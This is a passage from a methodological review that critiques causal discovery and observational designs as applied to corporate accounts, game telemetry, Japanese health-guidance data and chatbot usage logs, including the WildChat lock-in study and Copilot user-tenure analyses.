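| NTS-NOTEARS (nonlinear, for time series) | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (neural Granger method) | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS (linear, for time series) | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

In the second column, plain cross-correlation scores far higher than any of the discovery methods, but a baseline that ignores the companies does better still. For each pair, Jonnalagedda and colleagues calculated the share of *other* actions that the annotators had labelled direct for the same outcome. This label-only baseline scored 0.860. It works because actions rarely affect some outcomes directly. For example, only 2 of the 66 pairs involving "other comprehensive income" are direct, so ranking those pairs last is nearly always right.

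A method may therefore score well just by learning which outcomes tend to respond, without learning what any particular action does. Similarly, if reviewers of incident reports nearly always blame the AI system for bad advice and seldom for job loss, a method could agree with them most of the time without learning anything about particular systems.

The last two columns correct for this in different ways. For the third column, the researchers moved each company's actions by at least five quarters, reran the method and subtracted the new score from the original. Moving the dates breaks the link between an action and what followed it but keeps the differences between companies that act and companies that don't. LiNGAM still scored 0.643 on the shifted data, so most of its lead over guessing did not depend on when the actions happened. The last column replaces each score with its rank among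 all the actions scored for the same outcome, which reduces the label-only baseline to 0.5. Ranking may also discard some real effects that many actions share.

After that correction, cross-correlation leads the best discovery method by 0.643 to 0.579, and their 90% intervals overlap, so the gap between 0.824 and 0.700 overstates how much worse the discovery methods are. It is still fair to conclude that they added nothing to a simple correlation, which is disappointing because they are meant to separate direct effects from other associations.

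In the main runs, an extension of FCI for time series never drew an arrow from an action to an outcome for any of the 222 direct pairs. Nearly every link it kept had an arrowhead at both ends, which would mean that the two variables share a hidden cause and neither affects the other. Taken at face value, these results would mean that no corporate action affected the accounts. The researchers attribute the results to shortcuts they needed to make the algorithm run, not to hidden causes.

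### Why the scores were low

Many of the actions were too rare. Jonnalagedda and colleagues arrived at the earlier figure of about 752 occurrences by adding artificial effects of 0.1 standard deviations to the real data at random places and counting how often a simple comparison found them. With 200 occurrences it found the effect 47% of the time, against 80% with 752. The textbook formula for comparing a small group with a much larger one gives nearly the same answer:

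$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 784$$

Halving the effect quadruples the number required. The true number is probably higher still, because real actions are concentrated in fewer companies than the artificial ones were. Of the 222 direct pairs, 132 involve an action with too few occurrences. The simple comparison detected 31% of direct pairs in the quarter of pairs with the rarest actions and 80% in the quarter with the most common actions.

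Rarity can't explain why the associations that annotators called *not* direct looked so similar to the direct ones. In principle, the not-direct associations should disappear once the analyst holds the outcome's direct causes fixed. The researchers took those causes from the expert graph, so the method didn't have to identify them, which is the hardest part. For outcomes such as income and cash flow, the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533 after this adjustment. One reason is that companies often take several actions in the same quarter, so adjusting for the others removes part of a real effect. Between 64% and 83% of the not-direct associations remained, depending on how the researchers expressed the outcomes. Hidden common causes, or causes missing from the expert graph, could explain why.

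Wrong labels are a poor explanation for why the other methods trailed cross-correlation, because they would have lowered its score too. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, but the simple comparison scored 0.658 on all pairs and 0.647 on those with unanimous labels, so the disputed labels don't seem to drive the results. A model of the annotators' disagreements suggests that only about 6 of 148 detected not-direct pairs were really direct, or 13 under a different version of the model. Neither check would reveal a mistake that all three annotators shared.

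The restricted configurations are a better defence of at least some methods. PCMCI+ and the FCI extension could hold at most two variables fixed in their main search, because larger sets took too long with 82 variables and 2,899 companies. Raising that limit alone didn't help, but the algorithms might do better with the other restrictions removed too. On the other hand, the researchers used the labels to choose each method's preprocessing and, for the methods they tuned, the settings. An analyst without labels would probably get lower scores than those in the table.

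The strongest defence of these methods is that the data violate their stated assumptions. PCMCI+ assumes no hidden common causes, and LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, which a yes-or-no action can't have. Poor results on such data don't refute the theorems behind the methods. But usage logs violate many of the same assumptions, so this defence gives little reason to trust the methods there.

Another limitation of CauFin for chatbots is that it scores only arrows from an action to later outcomes. The dates therefore rule out most reverse causation in advance, though a bad January can still prompt an action in March, within the same quarter. The methods mainly had to distinguish direct effects from indirect effects and confounding. With two survey answers from the same day, they would also have to find the direction.

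### Which failures would carry over to AI logs

The dependence on units would carry over fully to logs of deployed AI, which mix minutes, messages, tokens and ratings. A method is unsuitable for these logs if its answer changes when an analyst switches from minutes to hours. Analysts can check this easily by running the method once in each unit.

If 15% of users are distressed, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to between 18% and 19%, which would matter a great deal in a popular product. For incidents, rarity would be a problem. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when researchers counted them for the study cited earlier. If each incident belongs to one type, at most one type could have 752 incidents, even before anyone separates them by developer or model. Incident reports also lack the comparison group that this calculation requires.

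Ordinary events in a log, such as flattering replies or refusals, may number in the millions, so developers can detect far weaker effects than the CauFin researchers could. Olko and colleagues' datasets had at most 8,000 observations, and some of the faint dependences they describe would be clear in a log. But more data would also reveal faint dependences produced by hidden causes, which PC would mistake for direct links. With ten million independent users, a correlation of 0.001 is statistically significant, and loneliness, age or time zone could easily produce one that large between almost any two variables. PC would then remove hardly any links and so orient hardly any arrows.

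Releases are a harder case, because a developer makes few of them and, as noted earlier, often changes several things at once.

Some other features of the company data probably have counterparts in logs:

- **Extreme values.** Even after trimming, 1% of the rows carried between 27% and 76% of each outcome's sum of squares. A few very heavy users could dominate an analysis of hours or messages in the same way.
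- **Persistence.** Five of the 11 outcomes changed so slowly that they were hard to tell from random walks. For some outcomes, nearly 90,000 company-quarters contained as much information as about 3,600 independent observations. Someone's loneliness or chatbot habit may also change little from month to month, so a year of monthly surveys is worth much less than twelve separate ones.
- **Variables that determine each other.** Total messages equal sessions times messages per session, and exact relations like this violate faithfulness outright.

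Analysts can measure all of these before running a discovery method. They can also repeat the shifted-date check by moving the release to a randomly chosen earlier month. If the method still finds that the release affected distress, it is responding to something else. The shift has to be longer than the period in which the analyst looks for effects. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues moved actions by only one quarter, the score stayed between 0.627 and 0.675 because the real effects were still inside the four-quarter window.

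## A test on product telemetry with self-selected users

Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, used data from a released online game whose players chose how to play, whereas CauFin used data from companies. They asked whether fighting other players on the first day makes people more likely to return the next day. The alternative is that keen players seek out fights and would have returned anyway.

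The product is a role-playing game, not an AI system, and its telemetry (the software's record of what each user does) contains no conversations. But the selection problem is the same, because players decide whether to fight, much as chatbot users decide how many hours to spend. The log contains a few signs of keenness but no direct measure of it. The game is easier to study in one respect, because its log shows whether a player came back, while a chatbot log rarely shows whether a user is distressed.

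The game had 77,698 users over five months. The analysis covers 1,280 paying players who were still active when they became eligible to fight others in an optional arena. Of these, 263 fought in their first 24 hours, and 89% of them returned the next day, against 65% of the rest. The two groups also differed in other ways:

| | Fought other players | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Connected a cryptocurrency wallet | 73% | 42% |
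| Battles against the computer | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Login sessions | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Time spent on the first level | 8.1 | 7.8 |

Dang and colleagues treat a connected wallet as a sign of commitment to the game. They sensibly claim an effect only for paying players who stayed active, but this restriction could bias the estimate within that group. If fighting and general enthusiasm for the game both lead people to pay, then analyzing only payers conditions on a collider, which can distort the relationship between fighting and enthusiasm.

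### From the log to an estimate

The analysis had four steps:

1. Run nine discovery algorithms at seven significance thresholds each, with constraints on which arrows they may draw.
2. Keep a graph only if it identifies the effect of fighting on return, and if enough fighters resemble non-fighters for a fair comparison.
3. Estimate the effect by adjusting for the variables that the graph indicates.
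4. Test the estimate with placebo, subsample and E-value checks.

Dang and colleagues call this effect-level validation because they judge a graph by the effect estimate it supports rather than by how many of its arrows are correct. A graph passes step 2 if it has no unresolved arrows and provides an adjustment set, a set of measured variables that blocks every non-causal path between fighting and return.

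Three of the algorithms (PC, GRaSP and BOSS) can return fully directed graphs, and they account for 21 runs. The other six are relatives of FCI, which allows for hidden causes, and the researchers scored their 42 runs separately. Only five of those runs, all from one algorithm, produced an estimate, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 39 percentage points. Producing no estimate seems appropriate for data that probably have hidden causes, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to promote the arena.

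The results of the 21 runs depended heavily on the constraints. The lightest version used only the fact that next-day return happens last, so it can't cause anything else in the data. Ten runs passed the screen, and in all ten graphs fighting had no causes, so there was nothing to adjust for and the estimate was the raw gap of 24 points. Such a graph identifies an effect only by assuming that the selection problem the study was about doesn't exist.

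When the researchers also forbade arrows from other variables into wallet connection, no runs passed, because every graph contained an unresolved arrow. With the full set of constraints, which is also based on how the game records its variables, all 21 runs passed and gave the same estimate of 17 points.

### From 24 points to 4

| Comparison | Estimated effect on next-day return |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24 points |
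| Adjusting for wallet connection, as the graphs indicate | 17 points |
| The same, after trimming | 14 points |
| Adjusting for a fuller set of variables | About 4 points, indistinguishable from zero |

The three algorithms' agreement in all 21 runs isn't independent confirmation of the estimate, because every run repeated the same calculation. The algorithms returned three different graphs, but in every graph wallet connection was the only cause of fighting, so all three implied the same adjustment set. Once the adjustment set is fixed, the estimate depends only on the data and the statistical formula.

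That adjustment set also rests on a mistake about time. Dang and colleagues state that they counted only activity from before a player's first fight, so fighting can't have caused the battles against the computer that they counted. But the graphs imply that it did. Fighters had played more than twice as many of these battles, a gap too large for wallet connection to explain. Since wallet connection is the only cause of fighting in the graphs, the gap has to come from arrows leading from fighting to the battles. If those arrows were correct, the analyst should not adjust for the battles, because adjusting for a consequence of fighting could remove part of its effect. Because the battles came first, they are instead a possible common cause of fighting and returning, and the analyst has to adjust for them.

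Trimming removes people whose estimated chance of fighting has no match in the other group. Here it removed 108 non-fighters but only two fighters, and the estimate fell from 17 to 14 points, so the removed non-fighters must have been unlikely to return. They were presumably among the least active players, which suggests that activity mattered for return in a way that wallet connection did not capture.

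It is odd that the full set of constraints left these arrows open when the time order was known. An analyst who trusts the order can simply adjust for everything measured before the first fight, without running a discovery algorithm at all. (This can occasionally add bias, if an earlier variable is itself a collider, but here that seems a smaller risk than ignoring how active people were.)

The 4-point estimate is therefore more credible than the 17-point one, with two reservations. First, it is imprecise. After weighting to make the groups comparable, the 263 fighters provide about as much information as 116 would in a balanced comparison. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is at least 7 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or 10 points. Second, the estimate depends on when the activity was counted. The study also describes the activity counts as totals for the first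 24 hours, the same period as the fights. If some of that activity came after a fight, adjusting for it could hide part of a real effect. The released data omit timestamps, so outsiders can't check.

### What the three checks can detect

The 14-point estimate passed a placebo check, kept its sign in a subsample check and had an E-value of 1.66, but none of these results revealed the problem with the adjustment set.

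**Placebo treatment.** The analyst shuffles the treatment labels at random among users and estimates the effect again. Shuffled labels can't affect anyone, so the new estimate should be close to zero, and it was (p = 0.96). But shuffling also breaks the link between treatment and every confounder. In the earlier survey, loneliness caused both heavy use and distress, and this confounding produced the entire 15-point gap in distress between heavy and other users. If an analyst shuffled the "heavy user" labels, both groups would have a distress rate of about 18%, so the false effect would pass the test.

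*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) explains that a placebo test is informative about a suspected bias only if that bias would also show up in the placebo analysis. One of its examples is a study of whether Russian television news affected voting in Ukraine. The study also checked whether places with a good signal for Russian sports channels voted for pro-Russian parties. If cultural ties to Russia explained both good reception and voting, the sports signal would probably have predicted votes too.

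A better placebo outcome in the game data is the number of battles that players fought against the computer before they ever fought another player, since later fights can't have affected it. Fighters had played about ten more of these battles than non-fighters, and wallet connection can't account for all of that difference, so the 17-point analysis fails the test. With a chatbot, an analyst could run the same test using distress that people reported before they signed up.

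The random-subsample check repeats the estimate on random parts of the data. A large change would suggest that a few users drive the result or that the statistical model is unstable. The estimate stayed positive in every subsample, though its size varied. This doesn't rule out confounding, because a random half of the players has roughly the same mix of keen and casual players as the whole. In *DoWhy*, which describes the software library that Dang and colleagues used, Sharma and Kiciman (2020) say that this check tests only the estimation step. They describe the placebo treatment as a test of the full analysis, including the assumed graph, which seems too generous when the placebo is a random shuffle. The library's later documentation, PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates*, more cautiously presents both checks as necessary conditions for a good estimator.

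**E-value.** This measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start from two risk ratios. One, a, is the ratio by which the confounder is more common among treated people, and the other, b, is the ratio by which it raises the risk of the outcome. Together they can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

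$$B = \frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

Setting both ratios equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and therefore

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

After adjustment for wallet connection, fighters were 1.19 times as likely as non-fighters to return, which gives an E-value of 1.66, or 1.48 for the lower end of the confidence interval. By comparison, VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections, which gives an E-value of 7.2.

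VanderWeele and Ding stress that an E-value has to be read alongside the list of variables already adjusted for, and here the analyst had adjusted for only one. The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain away the estimate, but adjusting for variables already in the dataset was enough to reduce the estimate to about 4 points. In the fuller analysis, the confidence interval includes zero, so the E-value for the confidence limit is 1, which means that no hidden confounding is needed to explain the result.

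Dang and colleagues rate their result "caution", the middle of three labels, because its sign is consistent but its size depends on the adjustment set. That label is fair for a scientific finding, but a company deciding whether to push new players into the arena would need to know the size.

### Simulated players with a known effect

Dang and colleagues simulated players for whom they could calculate the true effect, to measure how often wrong answers passed the checks. They created 100 datasets of 1,280 players for each of four situations and ran PC, GRaSP, BOSS and FCI at three thresholds. This time the constraints ruled out arrows from fighting to earlier activity.

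In one situation, a hidden trait affected both fighting and return. Of the runs that could produce a fully directed graph, 96.7% passed every check. All of the runs that passed gave a wrong answer, with an average error of 13.9 points. That error is as large as the whole trimmed estimate for the real game, although its size depends on how strong the researchers made the hidden trait. Larger samples probably would not help, because they make an estimate more precise without removing the confounding.

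Another situation is more worrying in a way, because the confounder was in the data. Its relationship with fighting was curved, so the linear association was close to zero. This could happen if both the weakest and the strongest players sought out fights. The algorithms usually missed the link and left the variable out of the adjustment set. Across repeated simulation runs, 95% to 99% of answers were wrong despite passing every check. Adjusting for all the earlier variables, with a model that allowed for curves, would have avoided this error.

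FCI is supposed to flag hidden causes, but its flags were almost uninformative here. It flagged a possible hidden cause near fighting or return in 53% of runs that had one and 48% of runs that didn't. A more specific sign, a double-headed arrow between fighting and return, appeared in 3.3% of runs with a hidden cause and 1.7% of runs without one. These figures come from one type of simulation and one sample size, so FCI might do better elsewhere.

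The simulation is also relevant to benchmarks that score methods by counting wrong links. Among the runs whose graphs were closest to the truth, 51% still missed the true effect by more than 5 points. A graph can have nearly every arrow right and still lack the one needed to answer the question. Perfect graphs gave safe answers, but only 8 of the 2,615 runs that passed the screen produced a perfect graph.

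### The same procedure in World of Warcraft

Dang and colleagues then applied the procedure to public records of World of Warcraft, another online role-playing game. They counted a character as fighting if it visited a player-versus-player zone after reaching level 10, and they used guild membership in place of wallet connection. Between 9,338 and 9,592 characters qualified, depending on how long they allowed for the visit.

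With the full constraints, two-thirds of runs passed the screen for comparable users, compared with all runs in the first game. Half of the passing runs gave impossible estimates, below −100 or above +100 percentage points. Such estimates can occur when an estimator divides by a very small probability of treatment, and they suggest that the screen was too weak.

The constraints also had different effects in the two games. In the first game, no run passed without the constraints based on how the game measures its variables. In World of Warcraft, dropping them raised the share of runs that passed from 67% to 81%, and the share with possible estimates from 33% to 67%. A developer therefore couldn't assume that constraints that worked on one product would work on another. Nobody knows the true effect of fighting in World of Warcraft, so the replication tests how the procedure behaves but not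 whether its answers are right.

### When an institution fixes the order of events

Some organisations run on a schedule that determines much of the causal graph in advance. *Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* (Okuda, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) used such a schedule to analyse four years of health checks for 107,261 people in Japan. After each annual check, people at high risk of heart disease may receive guidance on diet and exercise, and the next check measures their health again. The researchers ruled out arrows that go backward in time, including any from a check to the guidance that came before it. They then used a version of LiNGAM to learn the causal directions among five health measures, including body mass index (BMI) and blood pressure.

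These constraints avoid the mistake in the game study, where a fight seemed to cause earlier battles. But they also fix the arrows from guidance to health in advance, so the algorithm never tests whether guidance affects health or whether healthier, more motivated people complete the programme. The method also assumes that no hidden common causes remain.

Okuda and colleagues partly tested this by using assignment to the programme instead of completion. Assignment depends on waist size and other risk factors, not on motivation.

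| Change at the next check | Completed guidance | Assigned to guidance |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | −0.74 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.64 |

The fall in systolic pressure disappears. This may be because motivated people completed the programme and would have improved anyway, but dilution could also explain it, since many people assigned to guidance never receive it. In an earlier group of men, only 15.9% of those assigned received it. At that rate, a true effect of −0.74 would shrink to −0.12, just inside the confidence interval for assignment (−0.13 to 0.27).

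Diastolic pressure appears to rise, which dilution can't explain. Advice about diet and exercise is unlikely to raise it. More plausibly, people who meet the criteria for guidance differ from others in ways the model doesn't fully capture.

The 15.9% figure comes from Fukuma, Iizuka and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the National Health Guidance Intervention for Obesity and Cardiovascular Risks*. They evaluated the same national programme without a discovery algorithm, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Men qualified for guidance only if their waist measured at least 85 cm, and a man at 85.5 cm is probably much like one at 84.5 cm in motivation and health. Being assigned to guidance lowered BMI by 0.10 after a year, with no detectable change in blood pressure. The interval for diastolic pressure ran from −1.33 to 0.04,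 which excludes the rise of 0.64 that Okuda and colleagues estimated. The two studies cover different years and groups, so their results needn't match exactly. But another study with the same design, *Effect of the national lifestyle guidance intervention for metabolic syndrome*, also found a small reduction in BMI and no significant change in other cardiovascular risk factors.

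## Chat logs followed over time and across model releases

Most studies of chat logs describe conversations rather than individual users. If conversations become more sophisticated over six months, users may have learned to get more out of the chatbot, or more sophisticated users may have joined. To separate these explanations, an analyst has to follow the same users over time.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They selected people who appeared in the logs between April and September 2024 but not in the three months before, so most were probably new users. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

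### Selection that looks like learning

People who used Copilot on at least 26 days wrote longer sentences than those who used it on ten or fewer. They also used it for more professional work and were more likely to complete their tasks. Their completion rate for summary requests, for example, was 19 percentage points higher. A plausible explanation is that practice made them better.

Practice explains little of the difference between heavy and light users. Hicke and Tomlinson split each person's history into quarters and found that heavy users already stood out in the first. Between the first and last quarters, messages became 6–10% more complex, and task completion rose by at most 2%. Over the same six months, changes in the whole population were about three times larger than these individual changes, and differences between activity groups were about ten times larger than the individual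 changes.

New users seem to explain the population trend. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to learn. Among these people, those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction that the population as a whole changed.

This still leaves the causal direction partly open, because people were classified as heavy users by what they went on to do. Early success may have led people to come back more often, or something else, such as an office job, could have caused both the success and the heavy use. Average changes could also hide some people who improved and others who got worse. The completion measure is also rough. A language model assigned the labels, which mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task at all. When the two researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves, they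 agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

Comparisons by tenure, the time since someone joined, have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used Claude longer attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses, and presents this as evidence that they have developed better habits and strategies. The trade publication PPC Land describes the sample as conversations from one week in February 2026. It reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months were still more successful after adjustment for task, model, country and use case.

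A gap like this can arise without any learning. Suppose 1,000 people join a hypothetical chatbot. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, and these rates never change. After six months, 300 of the first group and 100 of the second are still using it. New users succeed 70% of the time on average, and six-month users 75%, because more of the less successful users left. Adjusting for task or country won't remove the gap if the two groups differ in skill at the same tasks. An analyst who compared the 400 remaining users' early and later conversations would see no change.

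New arrivals can also bias the comparison the other way. People who started using Copilot later wrote more complex messages than earlier users had, so comparing users by tenure on a single date could understate how much the longer-standing users had learned. An analyst who doesn't follow individuals can't assume that the gap between long-standing and new users overstates learning.

### Early habits

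Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, also found that habits form early and then persist. They used about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and separated the wording of each opening request (such as "please") from its content (such as "write a Python program"). Users kept bringing new kinds of request at a steady rate, but settled on two to four kinds of wording within about five sessions. This convergence nearly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, which is good evidence that people's wording does settle over time.

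The first few sessions may also shape later ones, though this is harder to show. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This could be because some people are simply more polite. To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each user a baseline tendency to use the word, and still found a large effect of early use.

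That check seems much weaker than it looks. Whether someone wrote "please" in their first five sessions doesn't change over time, so the regression can estimate its effect only by comparing different people. It also assumes that baseline politeness is unrelated to early use of "please", but polite people are more likely to write it early.

Suppose a tenth of users write "please" in 40% of their sessions, everyone else writes it in 2%, and nobody's habits ever change. About 92% of the first group and 10% of the second will write it at least once in their first five sessions. Taken together, the users who did so will write "please" in 22% of later sessions, against 2.4% for the users who did not. This ninefold difference is close to the observed one, even though early sessions have no effect on later ones in this example. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle causal claims.

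The same caution applies to the finding that people with more varied early wording kept using the chatbot for longer. People with more varied needs might both vary their wording more and keep using the chatbot for longer.

Zhu and colleagues also studied what happened when people changed models. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and GPT-4 fully from October 2023, and 246 users had enough sessions with both. Their first GPT-4 requests differed more from their last GPT-3.5 requests than those last requests differed from one another. They may have started experimenting again because the model was new. But these users chose when to switch, and may have done so because they had a new kind of task. The sessions compared across models were also further apart in sequence, which would make them less alike even if nobody had switched.

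### Releases as natural experiments

When a company replaces a model for everyone, users don't choose the date, so the release may be a natural experiment, an event outside users' control that changes their exposure roughly as an experimenter would.

The regression discontinuity design in the Japanese health study used a waist measurement as its cutoff. With releases, the cutoff is a date. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) explains that the analyst fits one line to the data before the event and another to the data after it. In one equation, with a switch at time t₀,

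$$Y_t = a + bt + D_t\,[\,c + d\,(t - t_0)\,] + e_t$$

where Dₜ is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. The number c is the jump in the outcome at the switch, d is the change in its slope, and eₜ is noise. To interpret either one as an effect of the switch, the analyst has to assume that the outcome would otherwise have continued along its old trend.

A regression kink design tests only for a change in slope. Researchers usually apply it to policies that themselves have a kink, such as unemployment benefits that rise with past earnings up to a cap. If the slope of time out of work against past earnings also changes at the cap, the benefits are a likely cause, since little else should change there. A model switch fits less well because exposure jumps from one version to another, so a change in slope makes sense only if the new version's effects build up gradually. Slopes are also harder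 to estimate than levels, and a smooth curve can be mistaken for a bend at the chosen date.

With either design, a change in who uses the product can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose 10% of newcomers' chats and 4% of other users' chats show signs of dependence. If a release increases newcomers' share of chats from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 5.2% to 6.4%, even though nobody behaves differently. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used a jump-and-slope model to study posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A shift in average sentiment there could mean that members felt differently, or that the release prompted different members to post.

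A large log doesn't solve this, because millions of users who share a news event on the same day don't give millions of independent observations of what a release does. A version of the shifted-date check described earlier can help. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) used one to test whether optimising web content for AI search brought more visitors from ChatGPT. Over 47 weeks of data, the estimated jump at the intervention was 82% (p = 0.001). But when the researchers tried every candidate date in the 26 weeks before the intervention, some of those dates showed jumps about as large, and the p-value rose to 0.16.

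Researchers can also compare users of a new model with people who had no access to it or didn't use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared developers at one company who used AI with those who didn't, in the same months, after three successive Claude releases. Anything that affected all the developers equally cancels out. None of the three releases had a significant effect, and the estimates differed in sign. But so many developers had adopted AI that, after the last release, only 36 had at least one month without recorded use. This comparison also misses any effect that reaches users and non-users alike, and the few people who still avoid AI may be unusual.

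### The lock-in study

The most ambitious use of releases so far is by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs from training data and repeat them to users, who mistake the repetition for independent support. The next model then learns from these more confident users. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people exchange estimates of an unknown quantity. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a wrong answer when

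$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of this in real use by measuring the diversity of ideas in WildChat users' messages. They used a language model to extract millions of concepts, then arranged these in a tree from general to specific. For their main measure, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and the smallest shared branch always has 100, the score is 0.5. They were most interested in the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

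WildChat's logs covered three usable switches between model versions, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. On the main measure for these value-laden concepts, the trend in diversity turned significantly downward at all three. The second GPT-3.5 switch, to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, gave much less consistent results on the other measures. The table shows these results alongside regressions on the most active 1% of users, which estimate how each additional switch affected the diversity of a user's messages.

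| Measure of diversity | Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Effect per user |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, value-laden concepts | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.07) |
| Main measure, all concepts | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.50) |
| Main measure, without templated messages | Not significant (p = 0.15) | Down (p = 0.35) |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.98) |
| Spread across topics, value-laden | Up (p = 0.06) | Down (p = 0.035) |
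| Difference between chats, value-laden | Down (p = 0.63) | Down (p = 0.030) |

The per-user estimates are negative on all six measures but significant on only two, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, which requires p < 0.0083. The agreement in sign is weaker evidence than it appears, because all six measures come from the same users' messages. Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support, but "weak" seems more accurate. Following individual users was still the right way to address user selection.

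Even a clear kink would not show that retraining on users' data caused it, because a new version usually changes several other things at once. To isolate the feedback loop, a researcher would need two versions that differ only in whether their training data included recent user conversations, and outsiders don't have such a pair.

Other things can change on the same date as the model. Qiu and colleagues reduce this problem by using the dates when WildChat itself switched versions. These were usually later than OpenAI's releases, so news coverage of a release should have less influence. They also note that rival companies' releases didn't coincide with the switches. But users may have left for another service or found the site through a new link, and the researchers accept that other changes over time could affect the results. They say they are not yet certain why diversity fell.

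The longer trends don't fit the hypothesis neatly either. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

### Who uses WildChat

*WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, lists several selection problems. The site that collected the conversations ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so most of its users probably worked with technology. People also shared its address on particular Reddit forums, and its anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the site was free and needed no account, so it may have drawn people with lower incomes or from countries that ban ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless cite the WildChat paper when they describe the dataset as recording people's conversations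 "without self-selection bias".

In Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, programming made up 14.5% of conversations among the *least* active WildChat users, against 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. For creative writing, the figures were 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in their mix of tasks and subjects. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers processed the two datasets, but gaps this large are hard to explain by processing alone.

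An unusual group of users doesn't produce a kink by itself. If the same kinds of people used the site before and after a switch, the comparison would be fair for them. Unusual users are a problem for the other half of the lock-in study's feedback loop, where conversations shape the next model. OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat conversations, and Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles GPT use in general. Hicke and Tomlinson's results make that resemblance doubtful. The diversity of ideas among programmers and fiction writers on Hugging Face may be weak evidence about the conversations that shaped the next model.

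Qiu and colleagues also recognise self-selection in a separate analysis of heavy and light users in the same paper. They suggest that people who find the chatbot's answers less varied and helpful may stop using it, in which case lower diversity would cause lower use instead of the reverse.

### Uneven improvement within a version

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* addresses the problem that marketing campaigns and press coverage often begin on the same day as a model's release, so any of the three could cause a jump in use at launch. Its estimator therefore relies on differences between users of the same version. For example, a new version may improve more at coding than at writing, so a programmer would see a larger improvement than a novelist.

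For each user i and week t, the quality that the user experiences is

$$Q_{it} = \sum_c w_{ic}\, q_{c,v(t)}$$

where q is the rated quality of the current version v(t) at task type c, and w is the share of the user's activity devoted to that task. The analyst then subtracts the average for the version, which removes anything that affects all its users equally.

The shares come from an early period and stay fixed afterwards, to prevent reverse causation. If a model gets better at coding and people respond by coding more, their current shares are partly an effect of quality. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual habits barely change, which suggests that old shares should remain reasonably accurate, though new users have no earlier period to measure.

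So far, the estimator's only test has been on the synthetic data mentioned earlier, which cover 100,000 simulated users, 26 weeks and three versions. The true effect on active days was 1.0, and the uncorrected estimates were between 0.81 and 0.88. Ignoring versions gave 0.63, and using current task shares gave 0.62. A correction for noise in the shares brought the estimate to 1.02. For session length, though, the same correction moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, further from the true value of 0.400.

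A bigger concern is that the estimator may use little information from uneven improvement. In the synthetic data, coding quality rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing quality from 2.79 to 3.77, so the improvements differ by only 0.07. Before the improvements, someone who only codes gets quality 0.71 higher than someone who only writes, and afterward the gap is still 0.64. Most of the variation between these two users is therefore a lasting difference between a programmer and a writer.

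If programmers use the product on more days because of their jobs, the estimator could attribute this to quality. It adjusts for subscription type and earlier engagement, which should help. The paper acknowledges that the method fails if programmers' and writers' engagement would have followed different trends anyway. We can't use simulated users to check whether this is true of real users.

### One name, several models

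All of these designs require knowing which model people were using, as do the invariance methods described earlier when they treat versions as environments. The name in a log may not be enough to identify the model.

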